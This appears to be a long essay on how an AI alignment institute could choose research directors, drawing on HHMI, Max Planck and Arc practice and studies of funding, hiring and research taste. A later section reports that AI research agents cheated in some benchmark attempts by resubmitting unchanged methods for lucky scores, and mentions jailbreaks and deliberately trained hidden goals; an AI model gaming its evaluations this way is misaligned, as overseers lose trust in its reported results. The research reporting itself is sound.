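Arc opened in December 2021 and works with Stanford University, UC Berkeley and UC San Francisco. It recruits its senior scientists, called Core Investigators, through searches in particular fields. Recent searches covered neurobiology, immunology and computational science, according to Arc Institute's *Arc Core Investigators*. Some were open only to existing faculty at a partner university, while others were open to postdoctoral researchers ready to run their own laboratories.

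Arc appoints Core Investigators for renewable eight-year terms. Each gets a guaranteed annual budget for a laboratory, with no conditions on how the money is used. Arc Institute's *Arc's Scientific Community* gives the maximum laboratory size as 18 people, though Arc earlier gave it as 20. Arc said when it announced its 2023 appointments that Core Investigators "set the direction" of the institute's science.

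Arc's descriptions of the programme contain much less detail about how it chooses people. They don't list selection criteria or name the people who decide, and applicants have to check the individual calls for what to send. In some cases Stanford must also have a say. Arc Institute (2025) described a joint search with Stanford's bioengineering department for a senior scientist who would become both a Core Investigator and a Stanford professor, so presumably the candidate also has to meet the university's usual standard for professors.

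Arc's announcements give some idea of its taste, although press releases are a poor guide to a committee's reasons because every institution praises the people it hires. In 2023 Arc praised Hani Goodarzi, a cancer biologist, for innovative and technically complex work across several disciplines, and for wanting to do science that extended beyond his own laboratory. In 2025 it appointed John Pluvinage, who had just finished his neurology training and postdoctoral research. Pluvinage could not have applied to HHMI's investigator programme, which now requires at least seven years as an independent scientist.

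Arc lists nine Core Investigators, two of whom co-founded the institute. Nobody can yet say whether its method works, because Arc has made so few appointments and none has reached the end of an eight-year term.

### What the reviewers still have to agree on

An HHMI investigator can drop her research programme a year after her appointment and start something else, so HHMI's reviewers don't need to agree that her plan will succeed as long as they agree that she is an outstanding biologist. They judge that by the standards of biology.

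This is clearest in the qualities HHMI asked for in 2013. An investigator should pursue significant biological questions and keep pushing her field into new areas from its forefront. Reviewers can recognise a significant question if they share a rough picture of what biologists know and most want to find out. The scientists at the UC Davis workshop advised applicants to identify a major gap in their field and explain why they were the right people to close it. Alignment researchers with different agendas would disagree about where the gaps are.

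The grant requirement also brings back project review, because an applicant who already led a project with a national peer-reviewed grant had persuaded another panel that at least one of her plans was good. The science-policy blog Nintil argues that real funders always judge both people and projects, and offers an illustrative guess that HHMI might be 70% about people and 30% about projects. The argument is sound, since a panel that turns down a gifted scientist because it thinks her research is not worth doing is judging a project.

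Suppose an alignment institute uses HHMI's procedure, and a referee who thinks circuit analysis is hopeless reads a candidate's five excellent papers on circuits. He can confirm that the experiments are careful, but he is unlikely to call the questions significant. Because the institute funds people rather than projects, he doesn't vote on her next project, but his doubts about circuit analysis still count against her when he judges her past papers.

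The table compares the three institutions, using HHMI's 2013 round.

| | Max Planck Society | HHMI | Arc Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes candidates | Normally the institute's directors | Scientists apply themselves | Scientists apply to searches in particular fields |
| Main evidence | Achievements, fit with a planned research direction, outside experts' views | Five papers, a short research programme, two references and a talk | Arc's programme descriptions do not say |
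| Who decides | A section recommends and the Senate decides | HHMI, with advice from a panel of scientists | Arc's programme descriptions do not say |
| Number of appointments | Usually one post at a time | 27 from 1,155 applicants | Nine Core Investigators so far |
| What the appointee decides | The research of an institute or department | The research of her own laboratory | The research of her own laboratory |
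| What remains undefined | What counts as a special justification | How much weight each desired quality gets | The selection criteria |

Only the Max Planck Society decides on a research direction before it looks at candidates. HHMI and Arc choose fields broad enough for the panel to compare people. Any one appointee's science matters less at either, because she is one of several. HHMI had about 330 investigators in 2013, so it could tolerate being wrong about quite a few of them.

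### HHMI investigators and early-career prize winners

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and unanimously disliked the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi got the grant, ignored the advice to drop the third project and spent most of the money on it. It worked within four years, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he hadn't listened. He shared the 2007 Nobel Prize in medicine for the work.

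Azoulay and colleagues use this story to motivate their study but note that it might be unusual. They wanted to know whether scientists in general take more risks and produce better work when a funder gives them time and freedom. HHMI does not appoint scientists at random, so they needed a comparison group of scientists who could plausibly have been appointed.

The study compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 life scientists who had won one of five prestigious early-career prizes. Elite juries had chosen both groups for their promise rather than for a particular project. The prizes were worth only about a third of a typical NIH project grant, so the winners still relied mainly on NIH funding. The two groups had similar career ages, but before their appointments the HHMI scientists had published an average of 8.5 papers in the most-cited 1%, compared with 3.7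 for the prize winners.

The economists adjusted for this in several steps:

1. They estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment, *p*, from highly cited papers as senior author, NIH funding, gender, degree, type of laboratory and career age.
2. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records no prize winner could match, and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of an appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.
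3. They gave each prize winner a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*). Someone with an even chance of an appointment counted as one person, and someone with a 10% chance counted as a ninth of one.
4. They measured how much each scientist's output changed after the appointment date, and compared the change among HHMI investigators with the weighted change among prize winners.

The last step removes any fixed difference between people. If one scientist has always been more ambitious than another, this affects her output both before and after the appointment, so subtracting her earlier output from her later output cancels the effect.

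The estimated effect was largest for the most-cited papers. The figures below are increases in the number of papers per year, converted from the coefficients that Azoulay and colleagues report:

| Papers | Simple comparison of the groups | Change over time, without weights | Change over time, with weights (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 52% | 19% | 39% |
| Most-cited 25% | 67% | 24% | 31% |
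| Most-cited 5% | 108% | 34% | 55% |
| Most-cited 1% | 162% | 44% | 97% |

The near-doubling in the last row is much less certain than it sounds, though people who favour funding scientists rather than projects often quote it. The standard error implies a range from about 23% to over 200%, and the method without weights gives less than half the preferred estimate. But every method shows an increase, and with each one the increase is largest for the most-cited 1%.

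The two groups published at about the same rate for the first three years, and the HHMI scientists began publishing more only after four or five. This fits the idea that they used the freedom to start new work that took time to produce results. In interviews, some investigators said they had changed to a new disease, organism or discipline, while others had waited until their first renewal to try anything different.

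HHMI investigators also had about 35% more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if, allowing for its age, it did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. They stress the difference in flops because a jury that had merely picked future stars would not obviously have produced it.

However, the evidence from flops is weaker than it looks, because HHMI investigators published more papers overall and so would be expected to have more flops. With one of the weighting methods, total output rose by 26% and flops by 31%, which would leave the proportion of flops almost unchanged. A second measure, the number of papers in the least-cited quarter of the literature, showed no statistically clear difference.

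There is better evidence that the appointees took up new topics. The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical papers with standard keywords, and HHMI investigators' papers had newer keywords than the prize winners' papers did. On average, 8.5% of the keywords on the investigators' later papers had also appeared on their papers from before the appointment, compared with 10.4% for the prize winners. A wider range of journals also cited the investigators' work. None of these measures depends on whether the new research turned out well.

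### What the matching cannot rule out

The method can only adjust for differences that the economists could measure. An HHMI jury read the nominees' plans and may have recognised people who were about to try something new before their publications showed it. Such people might have changed direction on ordinary grants too. Azoulay and colleagues reply that similar scientists sat on the juries for the early-career prizes, so HHMI's jury was probably no better at spotting them. But HHMI's jury had more evidence to examine, because it usually chose people close to tenure, with several years of their own work, while the prize juries chose people at the very start of their independent careers.

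Nintil doubts that any adjustment could make the groups comparable. Before their appointments, the HHMI scientists already had 2.3 times as many papers in the most-cited 1% as the prize winners. By the end of the study they had 2.7 times as many over their whole careers, so most of the raw advantage existed before HHMI appointed them. Nintil also objects that the appointments date from the 1990s and that NIH grants have since become longer.

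Even if HHMI caused the difference, its scientists had more money, expert feedback and a prestigious title as well as freedom. Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, and cited other research suggesting that the title alone had little effect on citations. They could not separate the effect of choosing people over projects from the effects of longer support or better advice, because HHMI combines all three.

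A more basic limitation for a search committee is that the study doesn't test whether HHMI picked the right people. Azoulay and colleagues tried to isolate the award's effect by adjusting statistically for any difference in ability between the people HHMI chose and the people it might have chosen. If they succeeded, the study shows that talented scientists do more with HHMI's support. Testing the selection would require following the candidates HHMI nearly appointed, and the study had no information on them.

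They also found that when HHMI investigators applied for NIH grants, NIH panels gave them worse scores than they gave the prize winners. The investigators may have put less effort into these applications because they already had funding, or the panels may have disliked the kind of research that HHMI encouraged. If the second explanation is right, two groups of expert biologists disagreed about overlapping work by the same people, even in a field with a well-established paradigm.

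### Other comparisons of people and projects

NIH started its own person-based programme, the Director's Pioneer Award, in 2004. NIH's *Pioneer Comparison Evaluations* reports that many researchers felt past innovation reliably predicted future achievement and that reviewers should give it more weight. Applicants wrote a five-page essay, and a panel interviewed the finalists. Winners got $500,000 a year for five years, for work substantially different from anything they had done before.

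Lal, Wilson and colleagues (2012), in *An Outcome Evaluation of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Director’s Pioneer*, used citation data and expert reviews to compare the first three groups of Pioneer Award winners with other scientists. Anderson (2013) summarised the expert reviews for NIH in *Evaluation of the NIH Director’s Pioneer Award Program-DP1*. The 94 experts wrote more than 1,500 reviews, covering up to five of each scientist's best papers, without seeing who had funded the research. They rated the 35 Pioneer winners' work as more innovative and more important than that of comparable scientists with standard NIH project grants, and about level with that of HHMI investigators.

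The Pioneer winners had about twice as much money as the comparison group with project grants, and the two groups published about the same number of papers per dollar. Anderson, who directed the NIH division that presented the results, acknowledged that the extra money might explain the difference. The evaluation also included finalists who did not win, and comparing them with the winners would be the best way to judge the selection. Anderson reported citation measures for these finalists but no expert ratings.

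A newer NIH scheme, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA), supports a scientist's whole research programme instead of a single project. An early analysis in FASEB's *Washington Update* found that established MIRA holders published more per year than similar scientists with project grants, and applied for fewer other grants. But NIGMS (2024), the NIH institute that runs the scheme, reported that MIRA budgets are generally larger and the awards a year longer. Almost all early-stage researchers on MIRA grants received $250,000 a year, while the median for those on project grants was $210,000. The Good Science Project, which has collected recipients' praise for MIRA, has called for a randomised test. This would be more informative than another matched comparison, because none of these studies can fully separate the effect of the grant from differences between the scientists who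 get it.

Firmer recent evidence indicates that project review discourages risk. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied renewals of NIH project grants and measured risk in four ways, including how far a scientist had moved from her earlier work and how much she stood out from others in her field. On all four measures, NIH renewed the riskier grants at markedly lower rates, and the penalty was larger for new investigators. This is a reason to avoid project review, but it doesn't show that a panel choosing people would be more tolerant of risk.

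More time and money may not make everyone bolder either. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers how they would respond to hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to choose riskier projects, and made everyone more likely to slow down. Larger grants made people more likely to expand what they were already doing. These are survey answers rather than observed behaviour, but they suggest that scientists need some security before they will use their freedom. An alignment researcher who left a company for a fixed-term directorship might avoid risky projects if she expected to need another job afterwards.

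### Measuring success in alignment

Most of the evidence for HHMI's method depends on citations. Biologists who consider citations a crude measure can still accept that a technique like Capecchi's was cited often because many kinds of biologists found it useful. His reviewers had expected the experiment to fail, and when it succeeded they could see they had been wrong.

Anyone who repeated the HHMI study in alignment would first have to decide which papers to count. In a ranking of all machine-learning papers, a paper on making chatbots follow instructions could reach the top 1% largely because companies found the method useful in their products, while a theorem in agent foundations might get only a few dozen citations. A director who moved from theory to evaluations could double her number of highly cited papers without getting any closer to solving alignment, and in the study this would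 look like a success for person-based funding.

The expert ratings in the Pioneer evaluation don't rely on citations. The experts looked for research that changed the understanding of an important concept or challenged conventional wisdom. Alignment researchers would disagree about which work did that, so the ratings would depend on whom the evaluators invited, just as reference letters do.

The measures of new topics apply better to alignment, because a reader can see that a scientist has taken up a different question without agreeing that it is a good one. They also suggest that a committee may worry too much about a candidate's present agenda. Nine-tenths of the keywords on the HHMI investigators' later papers were new to their work, although keywords are narrow and a new one can describe a familiar problem. An interpretability researcher with the same freedom could be working on something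 else within ten years. That would be harder if she had hired a whole department of interpretability specialists, as a Max Planck director might.

HHMI's entry requirements would suit an alignment institute poorly. The field has so few experienced researchers that requiring seven years in an independent faculty post would exclude almost everyone. Those who qualified would mostly be established machine-learning professors who had come to alignment from other work. Arc's willingness to appoint people straight from postdoctoral training looks more useful, but Arc has not published how it decides who is ready.

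An alignment founder who appoints two or three directors also could not count on matching HHMI's average results. Over their careers, the 73 HHMI investigators published an average of 21 papers in the most-cited 1%, but the median was 16 and one scientist had 144. HHMI appoints enough people to have a fair chance of including someone like that. The founder could follow the same procedure equally well and appoint nobody like that, and might not find out for years, since even in biology the HHMI scientists did not pull ahead until the fourth or fifth year.

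## What can a committee judge without accepting the candidate's agenda?

A committee has to judge candidates by what they have already done and how they reason about it, because it cannot wait five years to find out whether an appointment worked. Some of this evidence should mean much the same to a referee who shares a candidate's research agenda as to one who thinks it is hopeless.

### Results that rivals use

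Researchers seldom build on a rival's result unless it works, though they cite their allies for many reasons. The committee can therefore ask each sceptical referee which of the candidate's findings, tools or datasets they have used, and what they would have done without them.

In a 2024 interpretability study, for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a language model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents assigned to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. The agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the refusal direction. A researcher who expects circuit analysis to fail could use Arditi's finding in the same way and tell a committee that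 it was useful.

If rivals use a candidate's work, that is strong evidence in her favor, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence against her. Researchers adopt tools and benchmarks quickly because they save work, while a theorist's rivals may have no occasion to use her theorem for years. A convenient dataset can also become widely used without measuring anything important.

### Predictions and their outcomes

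If a candidate understands her subject better than her rivals do, she should sometimes have been right when they were wrong. The committee can look for predictions she made in dated documents, such as grant proposals, preregistrations and old forum posts. It should score every prediction in each document rather than ask her for examples, because she will remember her successes better than her failures. It can also describe the same finished but unpublished experiments to all the finalists and ask them to predict the results.

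Even experts can find it hard to predict which of two research ideas will work better. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave experts 45 pairs of ideas from conference papers and asked which idea in each pair had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited five researchers for each of five topics, including alignment. The majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. Picking the best forecaster on each topic after seeing the results raised accuracy only to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older comparisons scored 64.4%, so the outcomes were not entirely unpredictable. The experts often favoured the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one.

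With 45 pairs, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, and Wen and colleagues deliberately chose difficult pairs. The experts spent only nine minutes on each and might have done better on their own projects. But a committee should be careful about treating agreement among referees as a sign of accuracy. Each expert agreed with the majority 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time.

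A committee can't identify a good forecaster from a handful of predictions. Someone who is right 60% of the time would have to make about 200 predictions before the committee could reliably distinguish her from someone guessing. She could also get a good record by predicting only safe things. A short record is more useful for seeing how she reacted when she was wrong, and whether she had predicted anything her rivals thought unlikely.

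### Dropped projects and signs of failure

The committee can ask each candidate to describe two or three lines of work she abandoned, what she had expected of each, which result changed her mind and how long she carried on afterwards. Former collaborators should give separate accounts, since the candidate has had years to polish hers. The Google DeepMind team that reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, and then gave them lower priority, could easily answer these questions.

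People also drop projects because the money runs out or the subject goes out of fashion, and a referee who never liked the project may give them too much credit for quitting. Persistence can be right too. NIH reviewers wanted Capecchi to give up the work that later won him a Nobel Prize.

The committee should ask the same question about the candidate's present agenda. Before her interview, she could write down what result would show that it was failing, when that result might arrive and what she would do next. An interpretability researcher might say she would stop if, after three years, her tools could not find hidden goals that other teams had deliberately trained into models. A referee who expects her to fail can still judge whether her test is fair. A theorist in agent foundations has fewer experiments to cite, but she could name an assumption that her whole programme depends on and explain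 how someone might refute it.

A stopping rule helps only if people can see that the programme has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes between an automated research programme that finds no solution, which everyone knows has failed, and one whose results look compelling but contain critical errors that nobody notices. A human director's programme can also fail in the second way, so the committee could also ask who outside the candidate's group could spot such an error, and whether she would give them access to the work.

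### Stating a rival's case

To show that she understands the agendas she rejects, a candidate can make the best case for one of them. She should do this aloud, because anyone can now get a language model to write a persuasive page. A researcher who holds that agenda then judges whether she got it right.

Misunderstandings are common enough to be worth testing for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton recorded pairs of AI safety researchers discussing why they had scored the same research proposals differently. One of the two had misread the proposal in 17% of the disagreements, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in another 9%. Most of the other disagreements were more fundamental. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently.

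A director who can state her rivals' views accurately is less likely to dismiss their results because she has misread them. But a skilled debater could pass the test without taking those views seriously, and a stubborn rival could reject any opponent's summary. Two judges from the rival agenda would be better than one, especially since they may disagree about what the best case is.

### Research taste

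Alignment researchers often say that a leader needs research taste, which the Alignment Forum's *Research Taste* defines as the intuitions that guide researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. In *My research process*, Neel Nanda describes it as a sense that, for example, a direction is promising or an explanation is too simple, and he pairs it with deep knowledge of the subject. He thinks these intuitions develop slowly through feedback, and that his own recommendations have had a "decent hit rate".

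Chris Olah, another leading interpretability researcher, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing an idea properly often takes several months. He suggests asking a respected mentor to rate ideas from 1 to 10 as a quicker substitute. This is a sensible way to learn, but the student may mostly acquire her mentor's taste. Two referees who trained with the same person could then praise a candidate's taste because it resembles their own.

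Baig and colleagues tested how far researchers' tastes agree. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical safety research. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals on the same question, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion alone did not increase agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. When the confident researcher had also scored the proposals at least two points apart, agreement was 83%, though only 18 comparisons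 met this condition.

Researchers therefore seem able to recognise large differences in quality when they feel sure of them. Competing proposals came from the same model and may have been about equally good, so the 53% could understate how much researchers agree about real projects. But the ten researchers came from only two organisations and judged only experimental work. A panel that included theorists would probably have agreed less.

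Baig and colleagues measured agreement, not whether the proposals would have worked, so their results don't show whose taste is good. Wen and colleagues did measure success, and their experts did no better than chance. An experienced researcher may still have excellent taste, but neither team found a quick way to detect it. A committee would do better to judge a candidate by the problems she has chosen over many years, and what came of them, than by how she reacts to ideas in an interview.

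### What psychologists know about hiring

Psychologists have spent decades comparing candidates' scores in selection processes with their later job performance. They call the correlation between the two a selection method's validity. It is 0 if the scores are no help in predicting performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the standard estimates of how well selection methods predict job performance were too high. Employers can only observe the performance of people they hired, who resemble each other more than the applicants did, and this makes the correlation between test scores and performance look weaker than it is. Earlier reviewers raised their estimates to correct for this. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job. Employers had chosen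 most of these people by other means, so those studies needed little correction. Some psychologists think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little, especially for tests of mental ability.

The estimates below come from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by the same team. Validity should exceed the "low" figure in about nine settings out of ten. The last column uses the new estimate to give the chance that the higher scorer of two candidates will do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

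| Method | Older estimate | New estimate | Low | Higher scorer does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions, and the interviewers score the answers on a scale they agreed on beforehand. In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job.

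These figures probably overstate how well a committee could choose a research director. Few of the studies are likely to have included anyone in a comparable job, and nobody supervises a director closely enough to grade her. The finalists will also be more alike than ordinary applicants, which makes them harder to rank. The committee could agree on how to score a candidate's account of a project that went wrong, but not an argument that interpretability will work.

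The more general finding, that methods based on the job itself tend to work better than tests of general ability or personality, should still apply. A committee could give each finalist the same three project plans by junior researchers and ask which she would fund and what she would tell the other two authors. Her reasons would matter more than her choice. Many senior appointments depend partly on unstructured chats over dinner, which deserve much less weight.

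### Past citations and future ones

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) examined the careers of 2,887 physicists to see whether scientists' earlier success predicts their later success. After adjusting for how many papers the physicists wrote at each age, it found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in their sequence of papers.

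They explained this with a simple model in which a paper's citations equal *Q* × *p*. Here *p* is luck, which varies from paper to paper, and *Q* is specific to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. With *Q*, the model could predict a scientist's later citations and prizes.

So past work predicts future work in this model, and only the timing of the biggest success is random. A candidate who wrote her best paper fifteen years ago is not necessarily past her peak. But one famous paper is weak evidence of a high *Q*, because it may owe a lot to luck, so the committee should look at how her papers have done in general. The HHMI juries of the 1990s looked above all for a "big hit", which is a noisier signal.

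The main weakness of *Q* is that it is based on citations, so it can reflect things other than skill that stay constant in a career, such as a prestigious employer, well-connected co-authors or an agenda with many followers. Many alignment candidates have also published too few papers for anyone to separate skill from luck, and a director's success depends heavily on papers that other people write.

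### Leading other people

The committee can judge how a candidate develops other scientists by listing everyone who spent more than a year in her group, including those who left early, and finding out what they did next. If several now choose their own problems and do well, she has probably taught them some judgement. A former member who has abandoned her agenda and still recommends her is an especially good sign. But famous supervisors attract students who would have succeeded anyway, and many alignment candidates are too young to have trained more than a few people.

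A candidate's former group members can also describe how she treated them, which her scientific record doesn't show. The Max Planck Society appoints directors with exceptional scientific achievements, and junior researchers have accused several of them of bullying. In 2016 the Society received complaints about a director at its Institute for Astrophysics and arranged coaching for her. The allegations became public in 2018. According to Physics World's *Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics hit by bullying allegations*, the director denied being racist. She said that she came from a generation used to high-pressure supervision, but that she had changed her behaviour substantially. The Society's president, Martin Stratmann, conceded that the complaints system was "not optimal".

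The institute surveyed its students and postdocs that May. Of the 61 who replied, 84% were satisfied or very satisfied with their supervisors, while three reported bullying and two reported sexual harassment. A committee that asked for the average opinion of supervision there would have heard that it was good. BuzzFeed News' *She Is The World's Most Renowned Empathy Researcher* reported that 30 scientists from about six other institutes came forward with similar accusations against directors after the outlet covered the astrophysics case.

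The Society then commissioned a survey of all its staff. More than 9,000 people took part, or 38% of the workforce according to the Max Planck Society's *Max-Planck-Gesellschaft publishes survey on work culture and work atmosphere*. Chemistry World's *Thousands of researchers asked about working culture following public reports of bullying* reported in 2019 that one in ten respondents had experienced bullying in the previous 12 months and one in five over a longer period. These figures cover bullying by anyone, not just by directors.

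For a joint investigation published in 2025, the German broadcaster DW and the magazine Der Spiegel interviewed more than 30 scientists. Over half described experiencing or witnessing misconduct by senior staff, often directors (DW, *Uncovered*, 2025). Most of the 20 people interviewed from one institute in Dresden said they had experienced, witnessed or known about misconduct by the same director. The Society replied on his behalf that he could not confirm making the remarks a former postdoc attributed to him, and it declined to comment on anonymous allegations.

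The Max Planck Society took Der Spiegel to court over the magazine's account of how the Society had handled two complaints. According to the Society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL’s appeal* (2026), a Munich appeal court confirmed in December 2025 that the magazine had made several false factual claims, and Der Spiegel corrected its article. The Society does not claim that the court decided whether any director had mistreated staff. It says it could not investigate either complaint because one complainant had not consented to a formal investigation and the other had not named his institute.

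These cases show that a committee can choose an outstanding scientist who leads people badly. They don't show that outstanding scientists are worse leaders than others, or that Max Planck institutes are worse than universities, since nobody made those comparisons. Public cases are also a poor guide to who behaves badly. Max Planck PhDnet, which represents the Society's doctoral researchers, counted publicised bullying reports against four of 54 female directors and one of 250 male directors. Women may have faced harsher judgement, or complaints about men may have stayed private more often. In either case, a clean public record is very weak evidence that a candidate treats people well.

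Most of the Max Planck Society's reforms deal with directors already in post. It hired an outside law firm to hear complaints, adopted a code of conduct and set up a central unit for internal investigations. According to the Society's *Reporting misconduct*, this unit leads the investigation when someone accuses a scientific member. The Society also lists onboarding, training and coaching among its preventive measures. Yet Germany's Federal Court of Audit found in 2024 that the Society still had no proper supervisory body. Many of DW's interviewees also had not reported misconduct because they feared the consequences.

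A committee can learn more from former staff before the appointment, when they have less to fear. Somebody from outside the field could choose people from the author lists of the candidate's old papers, ask them all the same questions and report the answers without names, a protection former staff will need in a field as small as alignment. Serious concerns about leadership should also rule candidates out, even if their papers are excellent, just as HHMI rejects Freeman Hrabowski applicants with weak mentoring plans.

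### Candidates whose best work is secret

A candidate from an AI company may have done her most important work on systems that the company won't describe. In one experiment, for example, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65% on their alignment test, while the version that Anthropic released scored 72%. To put the 2,400 examples in context, they used figures that developers of open models had published, not Anthropic's own. A search committee would struggle to find out who at Anthropic was responsible for the better result or how difficult it was to achieve.

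The committee could ask the company to let one or two referees read the work under a confidentiality agreement. If the company refuses, the candidate can usually still explain how she made decisions, which parts she did herself and what went wrong, without giving away technical details. Former colleagues who have left the company can check her account. Current colleagues know more, but they may want to keep her or have a stake in making the project look good.

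Rival researchers have not had the chance to criticize secret work, so a referee's assurance that it is brilliant should count for less than a published result that rivals have tried to refute. The committee also should not treat a company researcher's short publication list as evidence of weakness, because the company may have decided what she could publish. A work sample is fairest here, since a company researcher and a professor can attempt the same problem without relying on their past publications.

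### Directors and automated researchers

If AI systems can carry out alignment research, a committee may need to give less weight to a candidate's skill at running experiments. Chen and colleagues' study of August 2026 is the best test so far of whether they can. The researchers chose ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues then tested the resulting methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

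For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

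The comparison favours the agents. Each researcher submitted an idea once and could not improve it after seeing the results. The agents made about 150 attempts and kept the best, so their result would have benefited from luck as well as skill. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that stronger researchers with more time might have done better. Two of the three also work at Anthropic, which makes the agents.

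Another of their experiments bears more directly on what a director does. They started 30 new runs from an experienced human researcher's idea about which method to try, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The researcher's idea made no measurable difference to how well the runs did. Human ideas may still have helped, because the agents in both sets had read the same human-written literature.

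People still chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and those choices affected whether the results meant anything. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise. The study therefore suggests that deciding which failures matter, and whether a benchmark measures them, is becoming a larger part of a director's value. It doesn't show that people are better at this than AI systems, because the agents never chose the problems.

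Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for which researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and they estimated that other experienced researchers would do so 77% of the time. The test favors people because it measures agreement with what people prefer. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, so a committee making an appointment for seven or eight years should not assume that the gap will last.

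The study also covered only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. An agent working on an agenda without such measures would have no score to improve, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that people and other AI systems could both miss its mistakes. Even with benchmarks, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The agents also tended to follow the dominant literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. A director who gave them a popular problem without further direction could end up with an institute that mostly produces variations on one idea.

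A research director would need to know how experiments go wrong even if she rarely ran one. A committee could test this by giving each finalist an AI-written study with a serious hidden flaw, the code behind it and an afternoon to decide whether to believe the result. A theorist in agent foundations should get a flawed proof instead.

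## How does selection come to favour legible and fashionable work?

A search committee could ask its finalists all these questions and still keep appointing people from the same two or three research agendas. Two biases would push it towards them. One is a preference for legible work, whose quality an outsider can check quickly, for example by benchmarks, citations or venue. The other is a preference for fashionable work, on topics that currently attract a large share of the field's people, money and attention.

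Much research is both legible and fashionable. Anyone can compare two models' scores on a safety benchmark, and many people build such benchmarks. But a computer-verified proof is about as legible as research gets, even if only a dozen people care about the theorem, and sparse autoencoders became fashionable before anyone had a good way to check the results. The committee has to treat the biases towards legible and fashionable work separately, because correcting for one can make the other worse. It may rely on benchmark scores to avoid following fashion, or on famous researchers' enthusiasm because it distrusts benchmarks.

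### Drawing referees from an uneven field

Suppose 70% of the people qualified to act as referees follow agenda A, and the committee draws five of them at random. Assume that the draws are independent, so each referee has a 70% chance of coming from A whoever else the committee has drawn. The chance that A's followers hold a majority is then

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84.

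If every referee backs the candidate from her own agenda and the committee follows the majority, A gets about 84% of the appointments with 70% of the people. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. The same formula gives the odds for agendas of other sizes:

| Agenda's share of possible referees | At least one of the five | A majority of the five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | under 0.1% |
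| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 70% | over 99% | 84% | 17% |

If a tenth of the referees share a theorist's agenda, her panel would usually include none of them. Adding referees doesn't help her much: with nine instead of five, the chance of a majority for A rises to 90%. Combining the letters differently could offset some of this disadvantage, but only if the committee knows which agenda each referee follows.

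In practice, referees are unlikely to be drawn independently, because committees ask referees to suggest others. In the extreme case, the first referee names four people who share her agenda. A then holds a majority only 70% of the time, which is less than before, but every panel is unanimous. The committee would never see the disagreement in the field, and it could easily mistake agreement among one referee's contacts for a consensus.

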